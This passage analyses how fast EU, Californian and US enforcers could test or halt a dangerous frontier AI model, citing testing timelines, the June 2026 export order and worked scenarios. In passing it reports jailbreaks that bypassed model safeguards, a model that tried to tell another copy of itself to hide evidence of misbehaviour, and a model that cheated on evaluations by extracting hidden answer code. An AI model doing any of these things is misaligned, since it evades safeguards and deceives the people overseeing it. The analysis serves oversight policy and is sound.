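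When testing is voluntary, a developer can also withhold its model from the tester. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic did not give the UK institute the model before launching it on 1 September 2026, although it gave access to similar American organisations. This may have been a one-off. The institute had tested an earlier Mythos model in April and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just days before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

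Frequent releases also make it harder to test models before deployment. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks later. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ten weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Because the two September releases were two days apart, a regulator that wanted to test both models before release would have needed two teams at once.

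### How long testers get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is the best public overview of testing times. A blogger, miclchen, compiled it with an AI model and spot-checked the results. It covers only tests whose length was disclosed, so it may not be typical of the industry. These are the entries from 2025 onwards for METR, the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

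| Model | Release | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR: about a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR: 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR: 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR: three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute: less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR: two weeks |
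| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute: 8 days; CAISI: one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute: 3 working days; CAISI: one week |

The Code of Practice says at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. No test in the table lasted that long. GPT-5 is the only model METR had access to for about that long before release, and it spent three of the four weeks on the evaluation.

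A short test may produce no finding. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It expected the necessary experiments to take much longer and declined to give a formal assessment.

These testers had the developer's cooperation. For its own evaluation, the AI Office would also need time to consult the AI Board, adopt a decision demanding access and get the connection working. The European Commission's implementing regulation requires access "without undue delay" but does not set a number of days.

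### How long a binding order takes

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against the social network X on 18 December 2023, sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company on 5 December 2025. The case took almost two years, most of it after the preliminary findings.

The Commission was far quicker with TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos. On 22 April 2024 it opened a case, announced that it intended to suspend the rewards programme, and gave TikTok two days to object. TikTok itself suspended the programme on 24 April. On 5 August, 105 days after the case opened, the Commission made the company's promise to withdraw the programme from the EU legally binding.

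The TikTok Lite case is the better guide to an emergency, because the Commission was trying to stop a product rather than punish a company. But the Digital Services Act expressly allows interim measures, whereas the legal basis for using them against AI models is disputed. The Commission also never had to impose the measures, so the case shows only how quickly it can make a credible threat.

This table separates what the law requires from estimates of how long each step would take. The estimates assume that officials treat the case as urgent and that no court grants a delay.

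| Step | Legal minimum | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Full test of a model | None | 20 working days |
| Narrow test of one reported danger | None | 2 or 3 working days |
| EU measure under Article 93, ordinary procedure | Normally 10 working days for the provider to comment | 10 working days or more |
| EU interim measure | None stated | 3 working days |
| EU fine | 21 days for the provider to answer preliminary findings | One to two years |
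| California temporary restraining order | Normally notice by 10 a.m. on the previous court day | 3 court days, including drafting |

### The American order of June 2026

The US government took three days to act against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was for selected cyber defence partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms the main dates.

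| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using them; Anthropic withdraws both for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company removed both models within hours. The department had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would require. The government had used these letters to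 block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The order's legal basis was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from every country. The letter also cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technology. The essay casts doubt on whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model, because the user never sees its weights or source code. A company made a similar argument when it challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew the order.

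The facts were just as disputed. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic said every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same code.

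The government had advance notice. Anthropic says that US officials, the UK institute and others spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The possibly dangerous finding emerged too late for anyone to act on it before release. The government then moved quickly by issuing its order before settling the facts, which led to a withdrawal that lasted nearly three weeks.

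The case is therefore good evidence that a state can make the third interval very short, but not that it can judge a model quickly. Neither the AI Office nor California's Attorney General has a comparable licensing power.

The government came closer to acting before deployment with OpenAI's next release. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to delay a wider release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI complied without a binding order, but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

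### Three releases, worked through

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday 25 October 2027, and the model can help someone make a dangerous virus. These timelines use the estimates above and treat SB 1047 as if it were in force. They assume that the Commission or a judge accepts the legal grounds for an order, which would be uncertain in practice.

If a cooperative developer gave the AI Office full access on Monday 27 September, four weeks before a release on Monday 25 October, a full test would end on Friday 22 October, the last working day before release. An interim measure would then come on Wednesday 27 October, two days after release, and an ordinary measure would take until November.

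The Office can still succeed if the testers find the danger early. Under the ordinary procedure, they must find it by 8 October to leave the developer its ten working days to comment. Under the faster procedure for an interim measure, they have until 19 October, seven working days later.

In California, the Attorney General would first have to find consultants. If that took a week, testing would begin on 4 October, and evidence would have to be ready by 19 October for a hearing on the 22nd. The consultants would have 12 working days to find the danger, compared with 17 for the EU's testers. But with a developer this cooperative, either enforcer might only have to ask it to postpone deployment.

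This time the developer volunteers no information, but the biologist who tested the model comes forward with a warning on Monday 11 October, two weeks before release. The dates below are estimates.

| Date | AI Office | California's Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October | Receives her report | Receives her report |
| 13 October | Has consulted the AI Board; the Commission demands access | Is looking for an independent virologist |
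| 15 October | Gets access to the model | Is still preparing the evidence |
| 18 October | Starts repeating her test | Has a sworn statement from her and an expert opinion |
| 19 October | Confirms the danger | Drafts the application |
| 21 October | Is preparing an interim measure | Asks a judge for a temporary order |
| 22 October | The Commission issues the measure | The order is in force, if the judge granted it |

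Both enforcers could have just enough time to act before deployment, because the biologist has told them where to look. She got around the safeguards in an afternoon, so two days may be enough to repeat her work. There would not be time for a general search for dangers or for the ordinary EU procedure. If she had gone to the scientific panel instead, the AI Office's two-week period for processing an alert could have used up all the remaining time.

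California could act before deployment, because a judge can grant an order on sworn evidence before anyone has tested the model. If the judge granted the order on 21 October without hearing the company, the full hearing would normally have to follow by 5 November. The company's lawyers would then challenge the evidence, and the Attorney General would need better experts than those the office had found in a week.

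An interim measure does not require a completed evaluation, so if the biologist's documents were convincing enough, the Commission could also hold back the model in the first week and test it afterwards. Temporary orders are most valuable because they keep the model off the market during testing, the slowest part of the enforcer's work.

If the developer tells nobody about the model before putting it online on 25 October, neither enforcer can act before release, however fast its procedure. An interim measure or a temporary restraining order could follow on Thursday 28 October if outside researchers report the danger on the day of release.

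Unless people had already downloaded copies, that would limit public access to about three days, roughly as long as Fable 5 was available in June. The developer's silence would at least give the enforcer a clear breach to rely on.

| Case | EU, ordinary measure | EU, interim measure | California, temporary order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks of access | In time if testers find the danger in the first two weeks | In time if they find it by 19 October | In time if consultants find it by 19 October |
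| Warning two weeks ahead | Too late | Just in time | Just in time |
| No warning | Too late | About three days late | About three days late |

When the enforcer can use a temporary order, assessing the model takes up most of the time. In the first case, a full test takes 20 working days and an interim measure takes three. Faster courts or decisions would therefore help less than earlier access to a nearly finished model, or a rule requiring the developer to wait before deploying it.

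EU merger law requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Commission and wait for clearance before completing the deal, which takes up to 25 working days in a straightforward case. A similar rule for AI models, with four weeks for testing and two for comments, would impose a six-week wait, half the time between Anthropic's June and September releases.

### Models that stay inside the company

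A developer can start using a model internally as soon as it works, without announcing a date. Leading developers reportedly have stronger models than the ones they sell. For these models, the first interval may be close to zero unless the developer or an employee tells someone.

Internal use can also reveal problems. According to METR (2026), OpenAI monitored its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that in some incidents the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI shared the incidents it found with METR voluntarily.

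SB 1047 would have covered such use. The California Legislature's final text would also have required the safety plan to explain how the tests addressed the possibility that the model could help create another covered model in a dangerous way. This requirement would have applied to a developer whose models do much of its AI research.

The boundary between internal use and testing would have caused disputes. If engineers had given a new model real programming work for a month and recorded its mistakes, the company could have called this an evaluation, and the Attorney General could have replied that the engineers also kept the code it wrote. The Attorney General would have had the better argument, because the exemption covered only uses "exclusively related" to training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance.

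California would have had the power to act before deployment but little information, because neither the compliance statement nor the audit was due before the first internal use. An employee could have warned the Attorney General earlier. The bill also required developers to let employees report concerns anonymously within the company and to update them monthly on the investigation, but a company could have ignored these reports until someone alerted the state.

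The EU has the opposite problem. It may learn from a notification that a large model is in training, but its power over a model that stays internal is uncertain. How far the Act reaches depends on what the developer does with the model:

- **An internal version of a released model.** The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model. An unreleased version of a model already on the EU market should therefore fall under the Act's safety duties. By this reasoning, the Act would cover Mythos 5 even if Anthropic offered only Fable 5 in Europe.
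- **A new model that supports a product.** The guidelines' rule on internal use that is essential to a service for others would probably cover a model that filters a chatbot's answers. It is less clear whether it would cover one that writes the chatbot's code.
- **A new model for research only.** This is where the Commission's case is weakest, because of the Act's exemption for research before release.

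The research exemption makes sense for a small experiment, but less sense for a company that runs thousands of copies of its strongest model for months and never intends to sell it. The Commission could argue that such use is not research "before" a market release, because no release is planned. But a court could rule that a model nobody places on the market falls outside the Act's scope.

If the courts accept the narrow reading, stricter rules for release could give developers a reason to keep their most dangerous models internal, where the AI Office has the least power. SB 1047 would have removed that incentive, since its ban would have covered both internal use and release. The American letter of June also restricted internal use, barring Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models.

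### Whether deterrence matters more than a last-minute order

Supporters of both laws could object that these timelines are the wrong measure, because most companies act without waiting for an order. A company that must test a model, record the results and answer for them later may delay a dangerous release itself, so the enforcer would not need to act before deployment.

Christoph argues that platforms took their duties under the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission ask for information and publish preliminary findings, long before any fine. TikTok gave up its rewards programme two days after the Commission threatened to suspend it.

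The events of June support the same conclusion. To get the restrictions lifted, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. The company also promised the US government more access to important new models and a share of its computing power for testing. Less than three months later, it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, which cannot penalise a developer. Other explanations are possible, such as American security concerns, but a developer has an obvious reason to cooperate most with the government that can shut its product down.

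Unlike orders, early duties also help without any action by an official. A company that has to secure its model's weights before training is less likely to lose them. That favours SB 1047, but the EU's fines, which are larger for most big companies, should give those companies a stronger reason to comply.

Deterrence works only on a company that recognises the danger, because a developer that believes its model is safe will release it however high the fine. Deterrence also works poorly when a company expects a rival to release first, or when the possible damage far exceeds what the company could pay. In these cases, someone outside the company has to be able to stop a release.

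The power to delay a launch at the last minute may also help deter violations. TikTok responded within days to the prospect of a suspension, while X, facing only a fine, fought its case for almost two years. The cases differ in other ways, since TikTok gave up one feature and the Commission was challenging several of X's practices. Even so, an enforcer that can delay a launch can threaten a company with an immediate loss, whereas a fine may arrive after several newer models have replaced the one in dispute.

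### Whether a test can settle the question

A more basic objection to all three timelines is that they assume a few weeks of testing can show whether a model is dangerous. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests how hard that can be. METR tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

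| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | About 11 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this partly on test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress. An official would find it difficult to defend that conclusion against the developer's lawyers.

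Better-behaved models could be even harder to judge. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected the model's fairly obvious misconduct. If a later model showed much less of it, the developer might have solved the problem, or the model might have learned to hide it. METR says testing just before release cannot determine which is true, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

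An official test would also add something to evaluations like METR's, because the AI Office would not need a developer's permission to act on what it found. OpenAI had the legal right to block METR's conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR says the company did not use its review to change any. METR warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

The objection is strongest against anyone who wants a test to prove that a model is safe. An enforcer often has an easier task, because one confirmed danger can justify a delay. The biologist has to show that the model gives usable instructions for making a virus and that its safeguards fail, but she does not have to measure everything the model can do.

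The enforcer still needs to know how serious a failure is. Anthropic argues that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop. It is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

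A developer has an interest in where that scale sets its thresholds, but the criteria are sensible. On Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could write the same code. The biologist's finding might score high on all four. A similar scale could help the Commission decide what counts as a serious risk, and could have helped a Californian judge decide whether a risk was "unreasonable".

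When tests can neither confirm nor rule out a danger, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The Commission must justify its measure, and California's Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge, so under both designs a release goes ahead when the evidence is unclear. If release required prior approval, the developer would instead have to wait until it could show that its model was safe enough. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 came close to requiring such approval with its certificate from an accredited auditor, but the auditor would have had to rely on the same inconclusive tests.
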